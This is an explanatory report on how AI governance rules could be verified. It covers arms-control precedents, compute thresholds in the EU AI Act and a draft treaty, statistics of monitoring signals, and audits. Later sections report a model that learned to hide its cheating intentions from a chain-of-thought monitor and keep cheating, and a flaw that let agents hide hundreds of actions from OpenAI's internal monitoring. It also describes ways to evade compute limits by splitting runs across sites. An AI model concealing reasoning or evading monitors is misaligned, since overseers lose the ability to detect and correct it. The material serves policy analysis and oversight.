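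The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. They needed no inspectors because intelligence services could usually tell from the guns, armour and construction methods whether a shipyard was building a warship.

### How strong is the evidence?

The histories are more persuasive than the counts, because only two episodes fall in the most favourable group and each rating rests on judgement. Where the four attributes supported different ratings, Vaynman and Volpe decided which mattered most. A researcher who weighed the attributes differently, or divided the periods at different points, could get a different table.

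Whether the outcomes support the theory is also open to interpretation. The theory predicts failure for the group that includes the Biological Weapons Convention, yet that agreement was reached. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support because its verification problems left it flawed. They also count the failed missile freeze of 1964 as consistent with the "modest" prospects they predicted for technologies that are hard to distinguish but have few uses. Both readings are reasonable, but a theory is hard to refute if it can fit both an agreement where it predicts failure and a failure where it predicts modest prospects. It is better at explaining what negotiators will struggle with than at predicting whether they will sign.

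As the technology changed, so did other things. By the 1970s the superpowers also had roughly equal strategic forces and better spy satellites, and either could explain why missile limits became possible. In response, Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 estimate in which American intelligence attributed its clearer picture to physical differences between the rockets rather than to better surveillance. This is good evidence against the satellite explanation, but it doesn't settle how much equal strength contributed. They say their theory holds "all else being equal" and accept that the balance of power and domestic politics also shape agreements. They also label several episodes as neutral, including limits on airships and torpedoes that the winners of a war imposed on the losers.

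The data's most important limitation for AI is that none of the 29 episodes concerns computer chips, because Vaynman and Volpe excluded components and means of production. In their appendix, they give semiconductors and high-performance computers a quick rating of low distinguishability and high integration, which would put them in the worst group. But they also explain that including such technologies would have made the theory look stronger than it should, since states had little reason to limit them in the first place. The data therefore contain no failed attempt to limit computing to learn from.

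### Data centres, training runs, weights and deployed models

A rule about AI might concern a building, a process, a file or a product in use, and the four attributes differ for each. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) makes a similar division for *foundation models*, large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, rated how easily an outsider could tell civilian from military use at each stage. Algorithms scored "very low", data "low", computing power "low/medium", software "medium" and military hardware "high".

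A data centre is easy to see, but its physical properties and how it was developed reveal little about what its owner plans to run. Deployment might help a little, because Hickey expects militaries to prefer older, sturdier chips in the field, where reliability matters more than speed. But intelligence analysis and weapons research could run on the same chips as commercial work. Converting a data centre to a prohibited use is fast because the operator only has to load a different program.

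The largest training runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and Hickey suggests that satellites and sensors could recognise one from its power use, water use and heat. That now looks optimistic for measurements of a whole site, because later research found that other computing can produce a power pattern that is scored as training. How a model is developed reveals little about its purpose, because a developer can use the same data and methods for a civilian or a military model. Under a compute threshold, a permitted run becomes a violation if it continues past the limit, even though the chips are doing the same thing as before.

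Stored **model weights** do worst on all four attributes. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Nothing about that drive shows whether its owner is allowed to have the model. The costly part of development is already over, and *fine-tuning*, a short round of further training on specialised data, can adapt the model to a new purpose at a small fraction of the original cost. Copies can also spread before anyone reacts. Meta's LLaMA model, for example, leaked onto the message board 4chan despite the company's attempts to restrict access (Lamberth and Scharre, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

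Inspectors may see the effects of a **deployed model** without seeing the model itself. A weapon guided by AI can look like one without it. The model's development offers few clues, since a model that answers customers' questions could be adapted to analyse intelligence. Its use can be more revealing, as when an uncrewed boat manoeuvres near another ship. But conversion to a prohibited use is very fast, and Lamberth and Scharre point out that a state could update the software after inspectors leave.

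Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposes a way to inspect a deployed system without reading all of its code. Suppose a rule requires a human to decide when a drone fires. Determining whether the drone has any AI on board is very hard, so inspectors would check only whether AI could be giving the command to fire. They would examine only the part that releases the weapon and trace where its commands come from, without access to the drone's operating system. If a command could come from a part closed to them, they would assume that AI might be giving it. They would also keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved code so that they could detect later changes. The owner would still have to let inspectors examine part of a weapon.

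### Can AI rules avoid the problem?

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges" because any sign that a system is military would be buried in its source code. Finding it would require access to the system's inner workings, which states would refuse because the same algorithms might reveal weaknesses in other forces or products. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* takes a similar view of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broadly human abilities. It observes that arms control has relied on tests, quantities or uses that others could see.

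Lamberth and Scharre start from the same problem, yet call AI arms control "difficult but not impossible". One of their proposals is to regulate physical features that outsiders can observe and owners cannot easily change, such as size, weight or payload. If states feared swarms of small autonomous drones, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile instead of only those carrying nuclear warheads.

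The drone example is weaker than the missile one. Vaynman and Volpe place recent drones in their worst group because so many military and civilian models look alike. Under a ban on armed drones, inspectors wouldn't need to tell autonomous drones from remote-controlled ones. They would still need to tell armed drones from unarmed ones, and an owner can quickly attach a small explosive to a commercial drone. Lamberth and Scharre's own test, that the feature be hard to change, favours limits on larger weapons.

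Hickey also prefers limits on weapons platforms to limits on models. A missile-defence system would need different hardware, not just better software, to hit distant targets. Limiting platforms works when the danger is a weapon guided by AI, but not when it is the model itself, which could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about behaviour as an alternative to limits on the technology, but acknowledge that other states could respond only after the damage was done. Lamberth and Scharre imagine rules for how uncrewed ships act near other vessels. They say such rules would not work for AI in nuclear command and control, because a rival cannot watch it. They also say a software update can change behaviour overnight. A record of good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence about an AI system than about a piece of machinery.

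The disagreement is sharpest over computing power. Lamberth and Scharre think limits on large-scale computing could be particularly effective, because chips are physical objects and the most advanced models need so many of them. Daley takes a middle position. A large cluster is like a missile silo because it is a fixed installation that is hard to conceal, but it is also like a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

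Part of this dispute arises because the two sides are considering different rules. Vaynman and Volpe are right that a ban on military uses of AI would require monitors to tell military models from civilian ones. A requirement to declare every large training run would cover both, so monitors would instead have to tell large training runs from other computing, which is a narrower technical problem. But they would still need to get close to the chips, so this rule would not solve the problem of integration.

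### How much is a signal worth?

Ratings of "low" and "high" describe a whole technology, but monitors deal with particular signals, such as a power reading or a gap in a log. The worth of a signal depends on how much likelier it is when someone is breaking the rule than when everyone is keeping it:

*likelihood ratio = chance of the signal under breach ÷ chance of the signal under compliance*

Suppose 95% of illegal training runs would make a site draw high power for six weeks, but 90% of busy commercial sites would draw the same power for as long. That power draw would be only about 1.06 times as likely at a site with an illegal run as at a busy commercial site. Checking for it would miss few violations but would be nearly useless for telling the two kinds of site apart. Daley recounts that negotiators over a nuclear test ban in 1963 faced a similar problem, because seismology could not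 always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake.

At the Votkinsk gate, seeing a canister on a railcar gave inspectors almost no help in telling a banned missile from a permitted one, while an X-ray measurement of the missile's second stage distinguished them very well.

When breaches are rare, even a check that separates them well from permitted activity can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a check flags 90% of breaches (its detection probability) and 5% of compliant runs (its false-alarm rate), so that a breach is 18 times as likely to be flagged as a compliant run (its likelihood ratio). If developers declare 200 training runs in a year and 4 of them break the rule, the check flags on average 3.6 of the 4 breaches and 9.8 of the 196 compliant runs, so only about 27% of its roughly 13 flags are correct.

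The same result follows from odds:

*odds of a breach after the signal = odds before it × likelihood ratio*

If 4 of the 200 runs are in breach, the odds that a given run is in breach are 4 to 196, or 1 to 49, before the check. A flag multiplies those odds by 18, to 18 to 49, so a flagged run has a 27% chance of being in breach. If only one of the 200 runs were in breach, about 8% of flags would be right. If 40 were, about 82% would be. The same check therefore produces a larger share of false flags when the parties comply more.

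A flag is therefore a reason to look again rather than grounds for an accusation. A clear result is more reassuring, because of the roughly 187 runs that pass, an average of 0.4 are in breach. That is about one in 500, compared with one in 50 before the check.

### When does a second check help?

Suppose monitors run a second check with the same error rates on each flagged run, and treat a run as suspect only if it fails both. If the checks are independent, the second wrongly flags only 5% of the 9.8 false alarms, leaving about 0.5. It also flags 90% of the real breaches that the first check caught, leaving 3.24.

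| | One check | Two independent checks | Two checks that share half their false alarms | Two checks that always agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches flagged, out of 4 | 3.6 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.6 |
| Compliant runs flagged, out of 196 | 9.8 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 87% | 39% | 27% |

Requiring two independent checks to both flag an activity raises the share of correct flags to 87%, because their likelihood ratios multiply to 324. It also lowers the chance of catching a breach from 90% to 81%.

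This gain depends on the checks failing for different reasons. If both read the same log of chip use, a faulty clock could make some compliant runs look too long, and both checks would flag them. If the two always agree, the second adds nothing. In the table's third case, which is probably closer to what monitors would meet, half of each check's false alarms have a shared cause and the remaining errors are independent. About five compliant runs then fail both checks, and only 39% of the flags are right.

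Checks that use different instruments can still share a flaw. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a power meter and a heat sensor measure almost the same thing. A scientific simulation that looks like training on the meter will probably look like training on the sensor too. Records of chip purchases, or an employee's account of what the chips were for, would be less likely to share this flaw.

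A shared flaw also helps anyone who sets out to cheat. The 90% in the example is an average over all breaches, but a cheater would choose the method that the check is worst at catching. If both checks depend on one log, a forged log defeats both.

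## Can a limit on training compute be observed?

Governments that fear dangerous AI models would struggle to limit the models' abilities directly, because nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for limiting training compute instead. Its draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to progress toward AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The European Union's AI Act also uses training compute, but only to decide which models need extra oversight.

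### Why compute became the proxy

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is currently the best measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can check it. But they call it an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it only as an initial filter.

The thousands of chips needed for a large training run also come from few companies. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them. Only one company, ASML, builds the most advanced machines for printing chips, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. China is developing its own supply chain, but for now a government that wanted to track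 new chips would have few factories to watch.

Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium for a similar reason. Baker noted that this material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. Chips may be the scarce ingredient of a large AI model in the same way, but the comparison fails in several ways. An inspector who arrives late can still detect plutonium's radiation, weigh the material and compare the result with the accounts. A chip gives off nothing that shows what it computed last month, and after a training run the same chips can start another the next day. Physics also determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling.

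Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for a numerical limit. The treaty is a better precedent for writing such a limit than for checking one. An underground explosion sends out shock waves that foreign seismographs can record. A training run uses power and produces heat, but a distant observer cannot tell from either how many operations went into a model.

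### Two ways to count

One way to estimate training compute starts from the hardware:

*training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds*

Suppose 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, meaning that they achieve 40% of their top speed in practice. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

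The other way starts from the workload:

*training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens*

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments in the training data. The 6 is there because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 13 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³), which is also about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

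A verifier can use each count to check the other. Suppose a developer declares this run, but the chips were busy for 180 days at the same utilisation. The hardware count would be about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer would have to explain the undeclared half. This check works only if the two counts come from independent sources.

Real counts would rarely agree so well. At 30% utilisation, the hardware count would fall to 2.3 × 10²⁵, and at 50% it would rise to 3.9 × 10²⁵. The workload formula can also be inaccurate. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, warn that training compute is hard to estimate for complex architectures. Many models, for example, use only some of their parameters on each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used a tenth of them, its training would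 take only 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and an inspector who knew only its total parameter count would overstate the compute tenfold.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) accept either method. The estimates must be accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. That margin is reasonable for a reporting duty, but it means that a developer who reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used almost 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the Act's threshold.

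A precise limit also needs a definition of an operation. Chips work faster when they use shorter, less exact numbers, so a developer might try to lower the count by converting everything into a more favourable format. Under the draft treaty, the count is the higher of the actual number of operations and the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format.

### The same chips could have served customers

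The hardware count shows how much computing the chips did or could have done, but not whether they trained a model. Running a finished model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of the figure for training. At the same utilisation, the 10,000 chips could have spent their 90 days processing 39 trillion tokens for users of the 400-billion-parameter model. That would be about 430 million answers a day at 1,000 tokens each, a plausible load for a popular service.

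Counting a site's chips gives a verifier an upper bound on the training compute the site could have used. A site with too few chips to reach the limit in the time available cannot have broken the rule alone, whatever it was running. If a site has enough chips, the verifier needs evidence from inside it to tell whether it broke the rule.

### What the rules require

The EU and the draft treaty attach very different consequences to their numbers.

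| Rule | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²³ FLOP | The EU presumes that a model that can generate text, images or video is a general-purpose model |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The EU presumes systemic risk; the developer must notify the Commission and keep assessing and reducing the risks |
| Draft treaty | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| Draft treaty | More than 10²² FLOP | The developer's government must report the run in advance; US and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
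| Draft treaty | More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban |
| Draft treaty | More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Draft treaty | Chips equal to more than 16 H100s | The owner must keep them in a declared, monitored site |

In the EU, training compute triggers obligations rather than a ban. A developer that crosses 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains, and must keep a record of how it estimated the compute. The developer may also contest the presumption that its model presents a systemic risk by showing that it does not, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

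The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. In the United States, an executive order that has since been revoked required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

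The draft treaty would require much more. Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, a government would have to give a new international body the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China would be present at the facility, and training could begin only after both had approved it in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

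Scher and colleagues set the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models below that level to be safe with current methods and want some room for those methods to improve. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By then, 50 to 100 models had passed the proposed limit, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. The draft therefore limits how much further training these models may receive, rather than trying to stop people from using them.

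The example run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would trigger reporting and risk-management duties in the EU, but it would violate the draft treaty because it is 31 times the treaty's limit.

### Treaty devices in the draft

The draft reuses most of the methods that arms-control negotiators used, though some suit computing better than others. SALT limited launchers because nobody could count warheads from space. Computing operations can't be counted that way either, so the draft also limits chips, measured against the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Anyone with chips equal to more than 16 H100s in one place, or networked to work together, would have to move them to a declared site or have their site monitored. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected.

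Scher and colleagues chose the cap to fit the limits on training. At 50% utilisation and with faster 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A verifier who finds every cluster above the cap therefore has two years before anyone could break the ban with a single cluster within it. The IAEA's goals for nuclear material similarly combine an amount with the time a state would need to misuse it.

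Like the INF Treaty, the draft bans a whole class, here all runs above a certain size, whatever their purpose. It also treats unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended. But it allows exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Each exception would create a problem like the one at Votkinsk, because a permitted run and a banned one may use the same chips in the same way.

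The draft also has a counterpart to the visible differences that SALT II required of bombers. The international body could require slow connections between chips at a site that only serves users, and an inspector can examine the cables. With the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data with each other in training than in inference, so slow cables would make the site bad at training, much as removing a bomber's equipment makes it bad at bombing.

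Governments would register their clusters by location, type, quantity and, where available, serial number. They would update the register at least every 90 days, announce transfers 14 days ahead, and be barred from hiding chips or rotating them between sites to evade monitoring. These rules resemble New START's identifiers and SALT's bans on concealment and, like them, depend on finding what a state has left off the register.

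The EU's rule on training compute is far easier to run than a limit between rival governments, because it relies on a company's own estimate, backed by the regulator's legal powers, which a rival government lacks.

### Better algorithms

Even a perfectly observable compute limit loses value if developers need less compute to reach the same result. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years:

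*compute needed = original compute ÷ gᵗ*

If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3 each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, the same result needs 1/27 of the compute after three years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. The table shows how these rates reduce the compute needed for a capability that first required 10²⁵ FLOP, with a factor of 10 a year as a middle case.

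| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after three years | Time until it fits under a 10²⁴ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | About 25 months |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 12 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | About 7 months |

The last row is hard to believe over three years, because it implies that a single H100 could train in about a day a model that once needed a large data centre. But even under the lowest estimate, a developer could legally reproduce the capability after just over two years. Progress may also come in jumps, and a verifier might get little warning of the next one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

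Limits on compute may slow this erosion. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to develop and test new algorithms, sometimes by training large models. But a method developed before the limit, or outside it, would still work.

### Capability from elsewhere

Developers can also improve a model after *pre-training*, the main, data-heavy stage of training. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and further training makes successful behaviour more likely. Both the EU's rule and the draft treaty count this as training, but it is hard to recognise. Generating the attempts is inference, so a monitor who sees only the chips' activity could mistake much of the run for ordinary service to users. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that devices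 need to exchange updates less often during reinforcement learning, which makes it easier to spread across sites. That would weaken the draft treaty's rule on slow cables.

A finished model can also do better by reasoning through more steps on each question, or by making many attempts and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a hypothetical capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers directly, but perhaps only 10²⁴ when it reasons longer or tries repeatedly. Ansari notes that neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked American order accounts for the computation used at inference.

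One remedy would be to combine training and inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a weighted sum of their logarithms. With equal weights, a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP that uses 10¹² FLOP per answer would score the same as one trained on 10²⁴ that uses 10¹⁴. But a verifier can't know the inference compute when training ends, since it depends on what users later do with the model. Barnett's partial answer is that if dangerous abilities need a great deal of inference, they may be feasible only on large clusters that verifiers already watch.

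Developers can also build on existing models. In *distillation*, they train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one to give it some of the larger model's ability. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For the example model, 1% would be about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is far below the EU's threshold but above the draft treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training. The draft would still let a developer use about a third of that amount.

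### Runs split across sites

A developer might also divide a run among several sites. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish a run spread over several clusters from one that relies on computers contributed by a community. They warn that both could make training harder to detect and shut down, and also warn of *compute structuring*, which resembles splitting a bank deposit to stay under a reporting limit.

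A developer could try to evade the draft's cap of 16 H100s by splitting a training run across many small clusters. One cluster of 16 would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If working apart didn't slow them down, 63 such clusters, with about 1,000 chips costing some $31 million in total, could do it in under 12 days. They would lose some speed, and the draft makes such a network illegal by treating chips that work together as one cluster. But a verifier would have to find the connections between 63 small sites, each of which looks permissible on its own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects cheats to choose methods like this once an agreement bans large runs, and concludes that verifiers may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

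### Can the limit keep up?

The obvious way to account for better algorithms is to lower the threshold. The draft would let the head of its international body change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. This process is much faster than renegotiating a treaty, though either government could block a permanent change.

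Repeatedly lowering the thresholds would soon require even a single chip to be at a declared site. If training became 3 times more efficient each year, the ban's threshold would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years to have the same effect, and the cap on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to about 0.6. Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. For this reason the draft also restricts research into more efficient training, which is harder to observe than a data centre because a few people can do it.

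In Europe, by contrast, France and Germany pushed to raise the EU threshold to ease the burden on local companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Whether an outdated threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A regulator must raise it as developers use more compute if the aim is to single out the most advanced models, but lower it as algorithms improve if the aim is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability.

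A developer could keep each stage of a training run under a compute threshold by splitting the run up, so aggregation rules count the stages together. The EU's total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training, 2 × 10²⁴ on generating data and 2 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning. Each stage is under the EU's threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ is over it. The rule is sensible, but it makes the regulator more dependent on the company's records, since the stages may run months apart on different chips.

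If a rule caps the number of chips in an unmonitored cluster, the verifier doesn't need to know how many stages a training run had or which algorithm it used. Barnett suggests also capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, as a response to training spread over many sites. This makes sense because training a large model requires memory for its weights and working data. But lowering either cap brings more owners under inspection.

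Critics of compute thresholds are right that the link between compute and danger is unstable. Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". How much this matters depends on what the threshold is used for. The EU uses its threshold as a filter. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork and may appeal successfully, and regulators can still designate a dangerous model that it misses. The draft treaty uses its threshold as a ban, which lets a dangerous model through if it is set too high and stops useful work if it is set too low. The EU can therefore tolerate a poorer proxy for danger than the draft treaty can.

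A limit on training also does little about a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty, notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Once someone has copied its weights, controlling the model would require monitoring clusters far smaller than the ones used to train it.

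## Which rules on developing and releasing models can be checked?

A limit on training compute does not cover what the developer trains on, how it tests the result or who can copy the weights. Lawmakers and developers have added rules on these matters, several of which became law or company policy in 2026. Most of these rules concern activity on a company's own computers, so outsiders learn little unless the company, an employee or an auditor provides evidence.

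| Duty | What an outsider can observe | Evidence of compliance | Evidence of a breach | Access needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | The release date and any published results | Dated results for the released version | No results, or results for another version | Test logs, and the weights or a fingerprint of them |
| Exclude certain data or training methods | The finished model's behaviour | Data lists and training code without the excluded item | The excluded item in the data or the code | All training data, code and logs |
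| Keep weights secure | Only a public leak | Few people with access; failed break-in attempts | Stray copies, or a break-in that nobody noticed | Access records, and permission to attempt a break-in |
| Limit automated AI research | Company statements and the pace of releases | Records of people choosing experiments | Experiments that AI systems started on their own | Logs of the systems' work; interviews with staff |
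| Pause a type of training | The announcement | No covered runs in the job records, and other work that explains the chips' use | A covered run, or a model whose weights changed during the pause | Job records, saved models and chip-use data |
| Submit to an outside audit | The published report and the auditor's name | A signed report from an independent auditor | No report, a financial tie or withheld documents | The contract, and the auditor's own account of its access |

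A developer can produce a document to show that it ran a test or hired an auditor, but to prove that it refrained from something, it would have to open all its records. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, list this "asymmetric burden of proof" among the challenges of checking AI agreements. They judge that states could not yet verify rules on the computing inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and a regulator with legal power over a company could start sooner.

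### What each duty leaves behind

Outsiders can see when a developer releases a model to the public and whether it had published test results by then, but not whether it tested the same version. An auditor could check this by comparing fingerprints of the weights taken at the test and at release. Internal use has no public start date. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model for long-running tasks that had failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed these failures, and it paused access. A duty that begins at public release would not have covered that use.

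A ban on a training method can be harder to check than it seems. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and a second model can read it for signs of cheating. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* reported on a 2025 OpenAI experiment that penalised a model for reasoning that showed such signs. The model learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. A rule might sensibly ban this penalty, but a model trained in breach of the rule would produce cleaner reasoning than one trained in compliance, so an inspector would have to read the code that scores the model during training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2026) that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to lie in this way, but outsiders have to trust his account.

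Rules that exclude certain data from training are similarly hard to check. An auditor can ask a model about a forbidden subject, but a good answer might draw on permitted sources, and a refusal might only mean that the developer trained the model to refuse.

A duty to take listed precautions against the theft of model weights is much easier to check than a duty not to lose them. A thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place, so outsiders find out only if the copy surfaces. Auditors could check precautions by, for example, counting how many people can read the files and hiring specialists to attempt a break-in. Precautions are only a proxy for security, though, because a foreign intelligence service may still steal the weights of a careful company, and a careless one may never attract a thief.

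Automated AI research has no sharp line between the permitted activity and the prohibited one. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company aims to build an automated AI researcher. It already uses *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Company data reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) show that agents' contribution to code and experiments grew between January and August, though they rarely did high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

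If a rule required a person to approve every experiment, the log would show an approval for each one whether that person had studied the proposal or clicked through three hundred in a day. Interviews with staff might reveal how carefully proposals were reviewed. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a breach, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

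### Audits and regulators

American law now includes one outside audit, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026. The act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including tests for catastrophic risk, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The ten topics do not include a pause or a ban on particular data.

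The Act lets the developer choose its own tests and security measures. Each year an auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following its own framework. A specific promise is easier to audit than a general standard, but this arrangement rewards a developer that promises little. If a framework commits the company only to "appropriate testing", the auditor will struggle to find a breach. A developer may also loosen its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

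Auditors must get "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require them to read these on its premises and can restrict their notes. State officials and the public get a redacted report, so they depend heavily on the auditor's judgement. The Act forbids financial ties between auditor and developer, and it forbids payment that depends on the result. But the developer still picks the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year.

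The Illinois reporting rules require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but unauthorised access to model weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Under that definition, a company would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois act the first in the United States to mandate outside audits of large AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that California and New York had no such requirement as of July. It adds that Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for employees' reports. Such a channel could matter for a duty such as a pause, where an employee may be the only witness. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal discussion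 draft under which the government would license the auditors that developers hire. OpenAI has called for California to amend its frontier law, SB 53, to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, which would at least leave logs for an auditor to read.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can request documents and other information from developers, fine them for misleading answers, and evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough. Information requests work well for checking whether a developer ran a required test, because the test should have produced a report. They work less well for checking whether a developer refrained from something prohibited, because the Commission would need some idea of which records to request.

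### Evaluators inside the company

An annual audit may come long after the events it examines. Some developers have therefore let in *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work inside the company for a time. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators access similar to employees', according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. Employees in different jobs presumably have different access, so the promise would have to list the systems and records it covers before anyone could show that OpenAI had broken it.

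OpenAI had already tried a version of this. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that evaluate AI safety, each had one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, under escort and on devices that stayed on the premises. They studied the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents and found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from it. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that they also estimated that only 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring. That estimate describes the system before OpenAI expanded it in August.

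No satellite or power meter could have produced such a figure, but the public can't check it. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and they had no independent right to disclose the redactions. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

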